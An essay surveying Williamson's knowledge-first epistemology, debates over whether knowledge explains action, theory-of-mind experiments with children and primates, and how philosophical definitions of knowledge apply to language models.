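Williamson describes knowledge as the most general factive mental state. Anyone who sees that it is raining, or remembers that it rained, knows it. Logins, in *Persistent burglars and knocks on doors*, explains why lucky guesses don't count as knowledge on this description. Someone who has never opened the local phone book may believe, correctly, that it has exactly 20,547 entries, without knowing it. "Believes truly" applies only when the belief is true, but it combines a mental state, believing, with a separate condition, truth.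 On Williamson's view, seeing and remembering aren't such combinations. He holds that belief plays the role of knowledge in a person's thinking, even when something has gone wrong and it isn't knowledge. A belief that falls short of knowledge is therefore defective, even if it is true.

Williamson came to take knowledge seriously partly by thinking about how we tell things apart. To discriminate two rods by length is to come to know that their lengths differ. If the rods are equally long, nobody can discriminate them, though someone may wrongly think they have. If discrimination required only rational belief, a careful person in misleading conditions could count as discriminating two equal rods, because they could rationally believe that the lengths differ. We could add that the belief must be true, but Williamson takes such additions as a sign that we started with the wrong mental state.

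### Can a state of mind depend on the outside world?

Whether a woman knows that it is raining depends partly on the weather, which is outside her mind. Many philosophers conclude from this that knowing can't be a purely mental state. Williamson's reply starts from content externalism, the widely held view that what a thought is about can depend on the thinker's surroundings.

Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge developed this view in the 1970s. In Williamson's version of their thought experiments, tigers never evolved in another world, but an unrelated species there looks just like them. The people there are exactly like us and use the word "tiger" for these animals. When one of them says "There are tigers", she expresses a true belief. It can't be the belief that there are tigers, because that would be false in her world. So she and her counterpart here are the same inside but believe different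 things.

In the tiger case, a difference in the world changes the content of an attitude but not the kind of attitude it is. Williamson then gives a case where the attitude changes and the content doesn't. Two people in the same internal state may both believe that it is raining, but only someone who is right can know it. If the world can help determine what people are thinking about, Williamson sees no reason why it can't help determine whether they know it.

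Williamson admits that content externalism doesn't entail this conclusion. But he thinks the usual objections to making attitudes depend on the world are also objections to making their content depend on it, and that they fail in both cases. One objection is that only what is inside the head can cause behaviour. He replies that the behaviour we want to explain usually involves the world. For example, a good explanation of why Napoleon invaded Russia is that he believed Russia was militarily vulnerable, which is a belief about Russia. Philosophers who want a purely internal kind of content also have trouble saying when two people share it, since no two people are ever in the same total internal state.

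The other objection is that people have special access to their own mental states but can't always tell whether they know something. Williamson replies that this access is limited, since people often find it hard to know what they believe or want. He also argues that people can know things without being in a position to know that they know them. For example, someone looking at a clock face without marks may know that the hand points somewhere between 3:05 and 3:15. In his simplest model of the case, she knows some proposition of this kind even though her evidence makes it almost certain that she doesn't know it.

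Treating knowledge as a mental state still has strange consequences. Bricker's *Knowledge as a (non-factive) mental state* gives the example of Abraham Lincoln, who died at 7:22 on the morning of 15 April 1865. At that moment, everyone who had known that Lincoln was president stopped knowing it, including settlers whom the news wouldn't reach for days. Content externalism has no consequence like this. If someone secretly moved you to a planet where a different liquid fills the rivers, your thoughts about "water" would come to be about that liquid only gradually, as you lived with it. Martin Smith concludes that the view requires a far more radical externalism than anyone had proposed before. Aidan McGlynn thinks these instantaneous changes are reason enough to be wary of it.

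Logins replies that the same is true of ordinary emotions. Suppose a man regrets that his fishmonger's shopfront is still blue, and while he is abroad the owner paints it red. He no longer regrets that it is still blue, because it isn't, though he feels the same as before. Anyone who denies for this reason that knowing is a mental state must also deny that regret, pride and disappointment are mental states. The reply has some force, but a critic could treat both regret and knowledge as internal states that we call by those names only when the relevant proposition is true.

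Nagel (2011), in *Knowledge as a mental state*, thinks the intuition that mental states must be inside the person is an illusion. She compares it to people's feeling that a moving object carries an inner push, which they have even though they allow for gravity when they catch the object. Similarly, when we judge what people know, we automatically take account of their surroundings, such as what lies in their line of sight, but we don't notice ourselves doing it. This is a good reason to distrust the intuition, but it leaves open whether knowing something makes any difference to what a person does.

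### Knowledge and action

Williamson at first connected knowledge with action by an analogy on which knowledge stands to belief as action stands to desire. Knowledge results when a belief fits the world by more than luck, and action results when someone intentionally makes the world fit a desire. Studying belief while ignoring knowledge would therefore be as odd as a philosopher of action studying only desire.

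Williamson first proposed that desire is to action as belief is to knowledge. The analogy never quite worked, because it tied action more closely to desire than to belief, and a decision needs both. He later decided that he had conceded too much to the belief-desire theory by starting from desire, and he now holds that intention is to action as belief is to knowledge.

Suppose a woman knows that her train leaves at nine, works out that she must set off by half past eight, and catches the train. Her reasoning starts from knowledge and ends in action. If the timetable has changed without her hearing of it, her reasoning starts from a mere belief, which plays the same part as the knowledge would have. If she twists her ankle on the stairs, her reasoning ends in a mere intention. Analyses of intentional action as intention plus success also run into something like Gettier cases. A man intends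 to smash his host's vase, and the thought makes him so nervous that he knocks it over and breaks it. His intention caused the vase to break, but he didn't break it intentionally.

An account of action must also cover desire, because practical reasoning uses desires along with beliefs. Williamson suggests that desires consist of beliefs, so that to want something is, roughly, to believe that it would be good if it happened. He calls this view "ultra-controversial". One objection is that wanting incompatible things can be rational, while believing them isn't. For example, you may want Mary to get a job and also want John to get the same job. Williamson replies that you then believe it would be good if Mary got it and good if John did, and both beliefs can be true. He accepts that desires can be mistaken. Sheep often want to eat irises, which are poisonous to them, and on his view this desire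 amounts to a false belief that irises would be good to eat.

The corrected analogy creates a problem for the claim that knowledge explains action better than belief does. If mere belief plays the same part in reasoning as knowledge, two people who reason from the same premise will form the same intention, even if only one of them knows the premise. Any difference in what they do must appear later, in response to what happens when they act.

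### The burglar and the diamond

Williamson's main example, from his 2000 book, is a burglar who spends all night ransacking a house, even though staying longer raises his risk of discovery. According to Williamson, a reasonable explanation is that the burglar knew there was a diamond in the house. It would be a worse explanation to say only that he had a true belief that there was one. He might have believed it only because of a tip that there was a diamond under the bed, when the house's only diamond was in a drawer. After finding nothing under the bed, he would probably go home. If he knew there was a diamond in the house, his belief wouldn't depend on a falsehood like this, so he would be less likely to give up.

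The argument is about probabilities, and some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose that 70% of burglars who truly believe there is a diamond in the house also know it, and that 90% of those who know it search all night. Of those who believe it truly without knowing it, only 30% do so. If we learn that a burglar has a true belief but not whether he has knowledge, the chance that he will search all night is

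0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72

If we learn that the burglar knows, the chance that he persists is 90%. How much this improves the prediction depends on how often burglars have true beliefs without knowledge. If 95% of burglars with true beliefs also had knowledge, true belief alone would predict persistence at 87%, so learning that a burglar knew would raise the estimate by only three percentage points.

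In another of Williamson's examples, someone is about to knock on your door and you are tempted not to answer. To predict whether he will be offended, you want to know whether he knows that you are in. If he does, he will probably go on believing it when nobody answers, and take offence. If he has a true belief but not knowledge, he is more likely to conclude that you are out.

Neither example shows that knowledge explains action better than every kind of belief. Williamson doesn't claim to have ruled out every combination of belief, truth and other conditions, because there are infinitely many. Instead, he suggests testing any proposed substitute that isn't equivalent to knowledge by looking for cases where someone has one without the other, and checking whether this affects what people do.

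### Would a resilient belief do as well?

Magnus and Cohen (2003), in *Williamson on knowledge and psychological explanation*, argue that in Williamson's cases, a belief that will survive scrutiny explains action just as well as knowledge does. The burglar keeps searching because his belief can survive what he discovers during the night, so we needn't mention knowledge to explain his search.

Logins replies that this phrase can mean two things. It may mean that the burglar is stubborn, but plenty of people who know things aren't stubborn about them. Or it may mean that his belief is secure because it is properly connected to the truth, in which case the phrase seems to describe knowledge. McGlynn, who otherwise criticises the knowledge-first view, gives a similar reply. Another problem is that "will survive" partly describes the outcome we want to predict. In the invented figures, 72 of every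 100 true believers search all night. If burglars give up only when they stop believing, those 72 are exactly the ones whose beliefs survive. Sorting burglars this way would predict their behaviour perfectly, but nobody could sort them when they arrived at the house.

A better version of the rival asks, at the start of the night, whether the burglar would still expect to find a diamond if he learned that there was none under the bed. This is close to Mark Kaplan's proposal, which appeals to confidence that would withstand learning certain further things. Such confidence isn't stubbornness, because strong evidence could still overturn it, and it isn't knowledge, because it can be false. For example, a burglar might have seen the diamond through the window at dusk, not knowing that the owner has since taken it to the bank. His belief is well supported and resilient but false, and he may search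 even longer than a burglar who knows, since he has no chance of finding the diamond. If we apply Williamson's recipe to this case, persistence seems to depend on resilience rather than knowledge.

Logins makes resilience part of his own explanation. He imagines many pairs of burglars who meet the same modest counter-evidence, such as an empty safe. In each pair, one burglar knew about the diamond and the other merely had a true belief about it. He thinks more of the knowers would keep their beliefs, and would do so because they knew. That seems plausible, but it makes knowledge useful here as a sign of resilience. Knowledge may still be easier to look for. We can often tell that someone knows something because we watched him find it out, whereas to measure his resilience we would have to work out how he would respond to many possible discoveries.

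Jens Kipper proposes a different substitute, a belief that lasts throughout the night. He shows that it correlates with searching all night more strongly than knowledge does, whether we measure the knowledge at the start or throughout. Logins replies that correlation isn't causation. If he walks around his office all afternoon while digesting his lunch, the digestion coincides with the walking but doesn't cause it. The comparison is weak, because believing at two in the morning that there is a diamond in the house surely helps keep a burglar looking at five past two. Logins has a stronger point, which is that Williamson asked which features of the situation *when the burglar entered* led him to stay. Kipper's answer doesn't explain why the belief lasted, and the burglar's initial knowledge is one possible explanation.

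### Is knowledge causally idle?

Many philosophers accept that a state is genuinely mental only if causal explanations of action require it. Knowledge could predict action very well and still fail this condition, just as a falling barometer predicts a storm without helping to cause it.

Bricker describes a burglar who enters a house knowing that a diamond is there. While he is searching, somebody removes it without his noticing. He no longer knows that it is there, but he searches exactly as before until he finds some sign that it has gone. Bernard Molyneux had used a similar case, and another in which a perfect physical copy replaces the burglar on his way to the house. The copy has never had any contact with the house, so he doesn't know that there is a diamond in it, but he also searches all night. The internal state alone seems to cause the search. Logins answers that Williamson claimed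 only that knowledge explains some such searches, not all of them. This defends the claim that mentioning knowledge is often useful, but it doesn't explain what knowledge contributes in the original case beyond what the internal state already does.

Magnus and Cohen explain why many philosophers expect knowledge to add nothing to belief in explaining action. These philosophers hold that causes work through local properties, as when one billiard ball moves another. A mental state that depends partly on the outside world can therefore affect behaviour only through the part of it that is inside the head. For knowledge, that part is belief, or justified belief, so an explanation that cites knowledge works only because knowledge includes that belief.

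Williamson argues that we can't divide knowledge into an internal condition and an external one. In one of his examples, Ann and Bob both tell a woman that an election was rigged, and it was. In the first case she trusts only Ann, who is reliable, while Bob isn't. In the second she trusts only Bob, who is reliable, while Ann isn't. She knows in both cases that the election was rigged. A third case combines her state of mind from the first with her surroundings from the second. She trusts only Ann, who is unreliable, so she doesn't know. If knowledge were just an internal condition plus an external one, she would know in the third case too, because her state of mind would meet the first condition and her surroundings would meet the second.

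Magnus and Cohen reply that this rules out only conditions that can vary independently of each other. We can still say that the woman trusts someone and that *this same person* is reliable. The internal part of her knowledge is then tied to a particular part of her surroundings, but it is still internal and may still be all that causes her action. The reply seems right to me about causation, but it doesn't show that the internal part gives the better explanation.

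Steglich-Petersen (2010), in *Williamson on Knowledge, Action, and Causation*, takes a position in between. He accepts that knowledge is sometimes essential to the power of a causal explanation, but denies that this makes knowledge itself a cause. For example, a hiker reaches a mountain hut because her map is correct. She would have followed the map the same way if the hut had burned down the day before, so its correctness didn't cause her steps, but it does explain why they led to a hut. Similarly, knowledge may be most useful for explaining success. A burglar who knows which drawer the diamond is in will probably leave with it, whereas one who is equally confident but wrong will not.

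Logins also has an argument about emotions rather than actions. The visitor at your door becomes angry that you are ignoring him. Robert Gordon holds that people can be angry, glad or upset that something is so only if it is so and they know it. If he is right, knowledge has effects within the mind even if it is never needed to explain behaviour. But if you have slipped out of the back door, the visitor may feel just as angry and behave the same way, and we would say he is angry because he *thinks* you are ignoring him. The argument therefore seems to depend heavily on how we describe emotions.

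### Does knowledge have to be true?

Critics usually blame the sudden, distant changes in what people know on knowledge being factive, which means that people can know only what is true. Bricker asks whether the knowledge-first view could avoid these changes by dropping this requirement, and considers three ways of doing so.

Ilkka Niiniluoto requires only that what people know be close to the truth, which would allow physicists to know Newton's mechanics although it is strictly false. This does little to solve the problem, because once Lincoln is dead, it isn't even nearly true that he is president. Wesley Buckwalter and John Turri require a representation to be accurate enough for the purpose at hand. A schoolchild could then know that pi is 3.14, while an engineer designing a satellite navigation system could not. But if someone changes the entry code to an office while an employee is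 at home, her memory of the old code immediately stops being accurate enough to get her in, so she loses her knowledge without touching the door.

The third approach follows sociologists who use "knowledge" for whatever a community accepts as known. Isolated settlers would then go on knowing that Lincoln was president until they heard of his death. If they all heard it at a town meeting except one woman who was ill in her cabin, the view would no longer be widely shared, and she would stop knowing it even though nothing in her mind had changed. Bricker concludes that the link between knowledge and the world outside the knower doesn't come only from factivity, the requirement that whatever is known is true. Dropping that requirement therefore does little to help someone who wants knowledge to be a purely internal state. Bricker isn't defending any of these accounts, and each has its own problems.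 On the second, for example, a hiker might know that her destination is 60 miles up the trail when it is only 15, provided that the mistake still gets her there.

### Four tests

The knowledge-first account can be tested with four questions that are easy to confuse. Does citing knowledge improve our explanations? Does knowledge itself help cause what people do? Is knowledge a natural category, one whose members have enough in common to be worth studying together? Does the account fit how people and animals actually understand minds?

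Williamson's account does fairly well on prediction and explanation. Knowledge predicts persistence better than true belief does whenever people who are merely right are easier to discourage, and it is especially good at explaining success. Its advantage over well-supported, resilient belief is much less clear, and it may have none in Williamson's example of the burglar who searches a house all night. The account does worse on causal role. Nobody has described a case in which removing a person's knowledge, while leaving everything inside her and everything she interacts with the same, changes what she does next. Williamson can reply that the same is true of beliefs about tigers, which also depend on the outside world, and that we don't usually deny that those beliefs cause action. That is a fair reply to anyone who accepts content externalism, but it shows only that knowledge's claim to a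 causal role is no weaker than belief's.

Philosophers disagree about the third test depending on which science they have in mind. Carruthers, in *Belief and Knowledge*, argues that factive states are not useful in cognitive science. Researchers who study vision or memory want to know how the processes work, whether or not the result is correct. They also generally assume that the mind operates on representations, which may be right or wrong. On that assumption, whether a representation is right depends on its relation to the world, so its being right can't be part of the mental state itself.

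Williamson can point to economists and computer scientists, who typically assume that each agent's information is always true when they model what several agents can learn from each other. They do this because it keeps the models simple. He also regards true belief that isn't knowledge as an artificial category, since it groups together beliefs based on lucky guesses, holograms and tips about the wrong hiding place. Knowledge therefore looks like a more natural category for studying how information passes between agents and the world than for studying the mechanisms inside one head. Nagel notes that psychologists who study how people understand each other routinely list knowledge among the mental states, which bears on the fourth test. But Carruthers points out that the concept people use is distinct from the nature of the state it picks out.

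## Do people and other animals track knowledge before belief?

The last of the four tests is whether the knowledge-first account fits how people and animals understand minds. In *Knowledge before Belief*, Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues (2021) review experiments on monkeys, apes, children and adults and conclude that the ability to attribute knowledge comes before the ability to attribute belief. A traditional view predicts the opposite order. On that view, we decide that John knows his keys are in his pocket by first working out that he believes it, then checking that the belief is true, well founded and so on. Attributing belief should then be the simpler ability and appear earlier in childhood. Psychologists had rarely asked which ability comes first, because most of them were testing for an understanding of false belief.

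### The false-belief task

In 1978 David Premack and Guy Woodruff reported in "Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?" that chimpanzees could pick out the solution to a problem somebody else faced. They concluded that chimpanzees recognise others' goals. Several philosophers, including Dennett, replied that a chimpanzee might know which solutions go with which problems without thinking about anybody's goals. They suggested testing instead whether animals understand that others can have false beliefs, because an animal that expects someone to act on a false belief can't be relying only on its own view of the world.

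Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned this suggestion into an experiment for children in 1983. In the best-known version, published two years later, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for it. Children usually give the right answer, the basket, only from the age of four. This false-belief task then became the standard test of theory of mind. In January 2018, Phillips searched Google Scholar for papers on theory of mind and found 7,930 that mentioned a belief task and 897 that mentioned a knowledge or ignorance task.

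Phillips and Norby, in *Factive Theory of Mind*, think this was a mistake. Anyone who passes the task has a theory of mind, but someone who fails may have one too. They compare using the task to testing whether infants can represent number by asking them about negative numbers. In their view, a theory of mind requires only tracking how another agent takes the world to be and keeping this separate from one's own view.

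Phillips and Norby explain the idea with maps. Your map contains everything you take to be true of a situation. If you have no theory of mind, you can predict what Sally will do only from your own map. With a simple theory of mind, you can make a second map for her by copying yours and removing whatever she has missed. They call this factive theory of mind, because nothing on her map contradicts yours. To represent a false belief, you must also be able to put something on her map that your own map rules out. The table shows what an observer with each ability would expect when Sally comes looking for a banana.

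| Observer's ability | Sally saw where it went | Sally saw nothing | Sally saw where it went, then it moved while she was away |
|---|---|---|---|
| One map only | She looks in the right place | She looks in the right place | She looks in the right place |
| Can remove things from her map | She looks in the right place | No expectation | No expectation |
| Can also add false things to her map | She looks in the right place | No expectation | She looks in the old place |

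Only the ability in the bottom row is enough for the false-belief task. To test for the ability in the middle row, Phillips and Norby propose a diverse-knowledge task. The subject can see into two rooms, each with two boxes, while another agent can see into only one of the rooms. An experimenter hides a banana in one box in each room. If the subject tracks what the agent knows, she should expect him to go to the correct box in the room he can see into, and have no expectation about the other room. When she fetches a banana herself, she should go to the correct box in either room. She can do both only if she keeps his view separate from her own, because no single map produces both responses.

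A child who fails the false-belief task may not realise that Sally has missed anything, or may realise it but be unable to keep in mind a situation that contradicts the facts. The diverse-knowledge task requires only the ability to recognise that someone has missed something. Phillips and Norby argue that the ability to keep a contrary situation in mind isn't specifically about minds, because we also need it to think about what would have happened if things had gone differently. Young children who fail verbal false-belief tasks also tend to fail questions about what would have happened, though they can answer similar questions about what will happen if something occurs.

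### Four marks of knowledge

Phillips and colleagues use four features of knowledge to check whether a subject is tracking knowledge or something else. First, knowledge is factive, so you can't think that Bob knows the moon landing was faked unless you think it was. Second, knowledge is more than true belief, so someone who happens to read the right time from a stopped clock doesn't know the time.

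The third is that others can know things you don't. You can think that Suzy knows where to buy an Italian newspaper without knowing where yourself. The fourth is that knowledge doesn't depend on any one sense. People can learn the same fact by sight, by hearing or by working it out.

### Monkeys and apes

Laurie Santos and colleagues gave wild-living rhesus macaques on an island in Puerto Rico one chance each to steal a grape. An experimenter put a grape in each of two see-through boxes with bells on their lids. The bells on one box had no ringers, and the monkey could hear the difference as the experimenter handled them. He then stepped back and put his head between his knees. Of the fourteen monkeys that tried to steal a grape, twelve chose the silent box. When he watched the monkey instead, eleven of sixteen chose the noisy one.

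Phillips and Norby describe this as a reversal of the preference, but monkeys choosing at random would produce a split at least as uneven as eleven to five about a fifth of the time. The difference between the two conditions is much harder to attribute to chance. It suggests that the monkeys avoided noise when it would give them away, but not when the experimenter could see them anyway.

Another experiment matches the middle row of the table. Monkeys watched a person see an object go into one of two boxes. They looked longer if she then reached into the wrong box, which researchers take as a sign of surprise. But if the object had moved while she was looking away, they looked equally long whichever box she chose, so they seemed to have no expectation about where she would reach.

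Monkeys also seem to distinguish knowledge from true belief. Horschler, Santos and MacLean showed monkeys a person watching fruit go into one of two boxes. While a screen blocked her view, either the fruit came out of its box and went straight back in, or the box moved off the fruit and back again. Her belief about where the fruit was stayed true in both cases. A monkey that tracked beliefs should expect her to reach for the right box both times, but the monkeys expected this only when the box had moved. The researchers got the same result with a larger sample.

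Apes can apparently treat someone as knowing more than the apes themselves do. In an experiment by Carla Krachun and colleagues, chimpanzees and bonobos saw a human competitor watch food go into one of two containers, but they couldn't see which one. The containers then changed places in full view of everyone, and the apes preferred the container the human reached for. They ignored his reach when they had seen the food go into the other container, so they weren't just copying him. When the containers changed places behind his back, five-year-old children worked out that they should choose the one he *wasn't* reaching for, but the apes didn't.

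### Children and adults

Six-month-old infants take account of what people have seen. If someone repeatedly reaches for one of two toys, infants expect her to keep choosing it, but not if she couldn't see the other toy when she was reaching. Fifteen-month-olds treat a person as knowing where a ball is if she moved the ramp that sent it there, even though she was facing away. She would have had to work this out, so the infants can't be relying only on what she saw.

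At the age of three, children can usually say who knows what is in a closed box, about a year before they pass the false-belief task. Most deaf and autistic children, and children in several non-Western cultures, master the two skills in the same order. William Fabricius and colleagues also found a pattern like the monkeys' in children aged four to six. In their story, Maxi knows his chocolate is in the red cupboard. While he is out, his sister takes it out, eats some, thinks of putting it in the green cupboard, then puts it back in the red one. The children often wrongly predict where Maxi will look.

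Adults judge what someone knows faster than what she thinks. In a 2018 experiment, Phillips and others had people read about a character who had a true belief, a false belief or no belief about something, then say as quickly as they could whether she "knows" it or, in other trials, whether she "thinks" it. People were faster with "knows", whether the right answer was yes or no. The same was true in French, where the word for "think" is more common than the word for "know". If people attributed knowledge by first attributing belief, "thinks" should have been faster. However, "she thinks it's in the drawer" often suggests that she might be wrong, and that alone may slow people's answers about what a knowledgeable character "thinks".

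People will even attribute knowledge without belief. In one study's scenario, a student called Kate has repeatedly learned the date of Queen Elizabeth's death. In the exam she isn't confident, decides to "just guess" and correctly writes 1603. Most participants said that Kate knew the date, but only a small minority said that she believed it.

The evidence that adults track knowledge automatically is weaker. Participants in a study by Dana Samson and colleagues had to say how many dots they could see on the walls of a room. They made more mistakes when a figure standing in the room could see a different number, even though the figure was irrelevant to the task. Critics suspect that the figure just drew people's attention to one wall. Phillips and Norby also object that people who mix up the figure's view with their own are failing to keep the two separate. Phillips and colleagues admit that,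 as far as they know, nobody has directly tested for any of the four marks in this kind of experiment.

Autistic people often have difficulty tracking other people's false beliefs, but less difficulty tracking what others know. In an eye-tracking study, their eye movements differed from non-autistic people's when a character had a false belief, but not when the character knew where something was. Autistic children still have some difficulty inferring what others know. Researchers have done little comparable work on other clinical groups.

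### One map for everybody

Williamson explains the priority of knowledge with an argument from the philosopher Robert Gordon. Keeping a separate map for every mind takes more effort than keeping one map of the shared world, assuming by default that others know what is on it, and marking what each of them has missed.

If you live in a group of ten and track a hundred things that matter to everyone, such as where the fruit trees are, a separate map for each person gives you a thousand entries to keep up to date. Also tracking how each of the other nine represents everyone else's view would take 81 more maps. But if each of the others has missed only five things, you could use a single map with a hundred entries and 45 marks showing who has missed what.

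Whether this method needs fewer marks depends on how much people have missed. If each of the others had missed 95 things, you would need 855 marks, and it would be easier to assume that they knew nothing and add the few things they did know. Williamson accepts that nobody knows most truths, such as which insects are under which stones. He thinks only that, for matters of interest to the people concerned, it is usually easier to start by assuming knowledge.

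Knowledge can also be easier to observe than belief. You can often tell whether someone sees an apple by checking her eyes and whether anything blocks her view, but not whether a sleeping person is dreaming of one. If you didn't eat the banana, you can be sure nobody knows you ate it, though you may wonder whether somebody believes it.

Williamson thinks the same default could explain how people coordinate after an announcement over a loudspeaker. In theory, they may need to know that everyone heard it, that everyone knows that everyone heard it, and so on without end. Under this default, if something is so, everyone knows it. Applying the default again gives "everyone knows that everyone knows it", and we can repeat this indefinitely. People can act as if they had all this knowledge without going through these steps or really having it.

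Phillips and colleagues instead think the ability to track knowledge evolved mainly for learning from others, because it is badly suited to predicting behaviour. It doesn't help you predict what someone will do when they disagree with you about the facts or are right by luck. If you think someone knows which of two boxes holds a ball and you don't know yourself, you can't predict which box they will open, but you can find the ball by watching them.

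People nevertheless use their judgements about what someone knows to predict what that person will do. In a study by John Turri, participants read short stories and said what a character knew, what she believed and what she would do. Their predictions followed their judgements about knowledge more closely than their judgements about belief. This result doesn't show whether such predictions are accurate.

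### Do infants and apes understand false beliefs after all?

Since 2005, several teams have reported that infants of about fifteen months or younger expect people to act on false beliefs. Others have failed to repeat some of the main findings. Phillips and colleagues don't take sides, but reply that infants track knowledge at six months and that there is little evidence of belief tracking before the age of one. One team did report belief tracking within the first year, and if that result held up, the gap between tracking knowledge and tracking belief would be much smaller in infancy than on verbal tasks.

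Three sets of studies published between 2016 and 2019 also suggest that great apes can anticipate actions based on false beliefs, though researchers disagree about how to interpret them. In a commentary, Fumihiro Kano and Josep Call infer that apes and people may track knowledge and belief with separate systems. In *Actual Knowledge*, their reply to this and other commentaries, Phillips and colleagues say that nobody has found a species that can track belief but not knowledge. That is a good reason to think knowledge tracking is more basic, but it doesn't show that belief tracking depends on it. Dilip Ninan suggests that to attribute a belief is to represent someone as acting as if she knew, which would explain such a dependence.

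### Would "has seen" be enough?

Several commentators proposed that monkeys and infants track something simpler than knowledge, such as whether a person has seen an object. One proposal is that animals mentally tag the objects another individual has encountered. Phillips and colleagues reply that an animal can't tag an object for someone else if it doesn't know the object is there. But apes treat others as knowing whether a box contains fruit even when the apes don't know themselves. Tracking what others have seen also can't explain why monkeys care about noise or why infants take account of what a person could infer from moving a ramp.

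These replies work against explanations that use a single simple relation, but an animal could use several. It might expect a person to find an object if she has seen or heard it since it last moved. This rule would explain why monkeys had no expectation after the fruit left its box and came back. Horschler and colleagues say their monkeys track "awareness" rather than knowledge. Williamson finds the distinction unclear, and the difference does shrink as the rule expands to cover memory and inference.

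It is also debatable whether the replaced fruit is a case of true belief without knowledge. If a colleague picks up your mug while you are out and puts it back in the same place, it seems natural to say you still know where it is. If you do, the monkeys and the children who lose track of Maxi are using a cruder concept of knowledge than ours.

### Does epistemology belong in psychology?

Pierre Jacob criticises Phillips and Norby in Cognition and Culture's *How relevant to the psychology of mindreading is knowledge-first epistemology?* He doubts that philosophers' distinction between knowledge and true belief matters much to psychologists. For example, if Mara has a true belief about where her key is, calling it knowledge doesn't guarantee that she will open her door. In *Actual Knowledge*, Phillips and colleagues answer a similar worry by separating a philosophical claim from a psychological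 one. Philosophers may be right that everyone who knows something also believes it, but people and monkeys could still represent somebody as knowing something without representing her as believing it. Phillips and colleagues support the psychological claim with experiments.

Jacob also points out that not knowing something is not obviously a mental state. Someone may fail to know that the banana is in the box because she has never thought about it, because she thinks it is elsewhere, or because she is right only by luck. People in these three situations may look in different places or not look at all, but an observer with only factive theory of mind can't tell them apart. This seems the most serious objection when the aim is to predict behavior. Phillips and Norby accept this limit, but they think an observer can have a theory of mind despite it.

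Another objection is that a map with the banana removed is only a shorter list of facts about bananas and boxes. Anne must also represent the map as Sally's, which is a thought about Sally's mind. Phillips and Norby would say that Anne does this by using the map to predict Sally's actions rather than to guide her own. But she can predict very little without knowing what Sally wants, and Jacob adds that desires aren't factive. *Actual Knowledge* suggests that people may first understand desires for real things, such as a biscuit on the table. If so, infants should have more trouble understanding that someone wants a biscuit she has already eaten, which future experiments could test.

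### How people misjudge what others know

If people start by assuming that others share their knowledge, they should sometimes fail to account for what others don't know. Adults do make this kind of mistake, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. Once they know how something turned out, they find it harder to judge what someone who doesn't know will believe.

To explain such errors, Bio and Khemlani propose in *Naïve epistemics* (2026) that people imagine a possible situation and tag it to show who knows or believes it. Keeping track of several possibilities strains working memory, so people tend to rely on the first one they imagine, and they sometimes give it the wrong tag. For example, suppose Olga knows that if there is an ace in the deck, there is also a queen. You can see an ace, but Olga can't. You can infer that there is a queen, and if you tag this conclusion as Olga's,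 you will wrongly think she knows it too.

Bio and Khemlani tested the theory by having people write or assemble their own conclusions about what characters knew and believed. They report that both the sensible conclusions and the systematic errors supported it. Marking one imagined situation with what different people know seems a lot like Gordon's shared map. But people could also make these errors if they started with a blank map for each person and copied too much onto it, so the errors alone don't show which default people use.

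### From an easy method to a good theory

Williamson treats the psychological evidence as only a hint that scientists should describe minds in terms of knowledge. He doesn't claim that they must do so because people and animals find it easy. Keeping one map would save effort for many possible kinds of thinker, not just humans. A science of minds that ignored knowledge would therefore describe most thinkers in terms unlike those they use for themselves and each other. He thinks such a science would start at a disadvantage but wouldn't be hopeless.

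The disadvantage may be small, because researchers with computers and plenty of time can keep a separate map for each mind they study. Phillips and colleagues compare knowledge tracking to the basic number sense that lets infants and monkeys recognise small numbers exactly and estimate large ones. Physics needs mathematics that goes well beyond this number sense. Similarly, children may learn to track knowledge in other minds first, but they still have to learn about belief to predict that Sally will look for her marble in the basket.

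## Do AI systems know things, and does saying so improve predictions?

Williamson thinks that a science of minds should use the concept of knowledge, and people already talk as if AI systems know things. Engineers have often counted a language model as knowing a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". But a model that answers "Berlin" may answer "Hamburg" when the sentence begins "The city which is the capital of Germany is called", which makes it hard to say what it knows. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) took five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and worked out what each would require of a language model.

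### Five definitions and a platypus

They applied three of the definitions to Llama 3 8B's correct statement that platypuses are mammals, and reached different conclusions about whether the model knew this.

The first definition, from Crispin Sartwell, is that knowledge is simply true belief. But to believe a claim, a model must also believe everything that follows from it and nothing that contradicts it. Llama answered that platypuses have fur, which is consistent with their being mammals. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't, which together imply that platypuses aren't mammals. So on this definition, Llama doesn't know that platypuses are mammals.

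That standard seems too harsh. People say "Mammals don't lay eggs" to state a rule that has exceptions, just as someone can say that birds fly without denying that penguins are birds. No human meets the standard either, because it would require anyone who believed the axioms of arithmetic to believe every theorem.

The second definition is justified true belief. Fierro and colleagues count a model's answer as justified if we can trace it to training documents that state it, or to sound reasoning. When they asked Llama for an explanation, its output described what makes an animal a mammal, noted that platypuses have warm blood, fur and milk, and said they belong to a small group of mammals that lay eggs. On this definition, Llama knows that platypuses are mammals if the reasoning is correct.

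The third definition, from J. L. Austin, counts a belief as knowledge if it helps the believer make correct and relevant predictions. It resembles the first definition, but the model only has to get the relevant consequences right, and only most of the time. Llama meets this definition because its rule about eggs is right for nearly all mammals.

The other two definitions are harder to apply. Linda Zagzebski defines knowledge as belief that arises from intellectual virtue. A model would meet this definition if it reached its answer only by aiming at the truth. To show this for the platypus answer, researchers might trace it to documents that the model can tell are reliable, or find that the network recalled the fact instead of guessing. How to do this is still an open question, so it is undecided whether the model knows the answer in this sense.

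The last definition, which is meant to capture Williamson's view, treats knowledge as basic and counts a model as knowing whatever is in its "knowledge bank". If the bank contains everything the model asserts, Llama knows that platypuses are mammals, but it also knows any falsehood it asserts. If the bank is a separate part of the network, Fierro and colleagues were not aware that anyone had found it. They recommend using other definitions. This one is also an odd version of Williamson's view, since he holds that people can know only truths, and the definition allows falsehoods in the bank.

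### What philosophers and computer scientists think

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, recruited through mailing lists and personal contacts. About half were philosophers and just over a third were computer scientists. Respondents rated an informal version of each definition from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). The table counts 1 and 2 as disagreeing, and 4 and 5 as agreeing.

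| Knowledge is... | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| true belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| belief from intellectual virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
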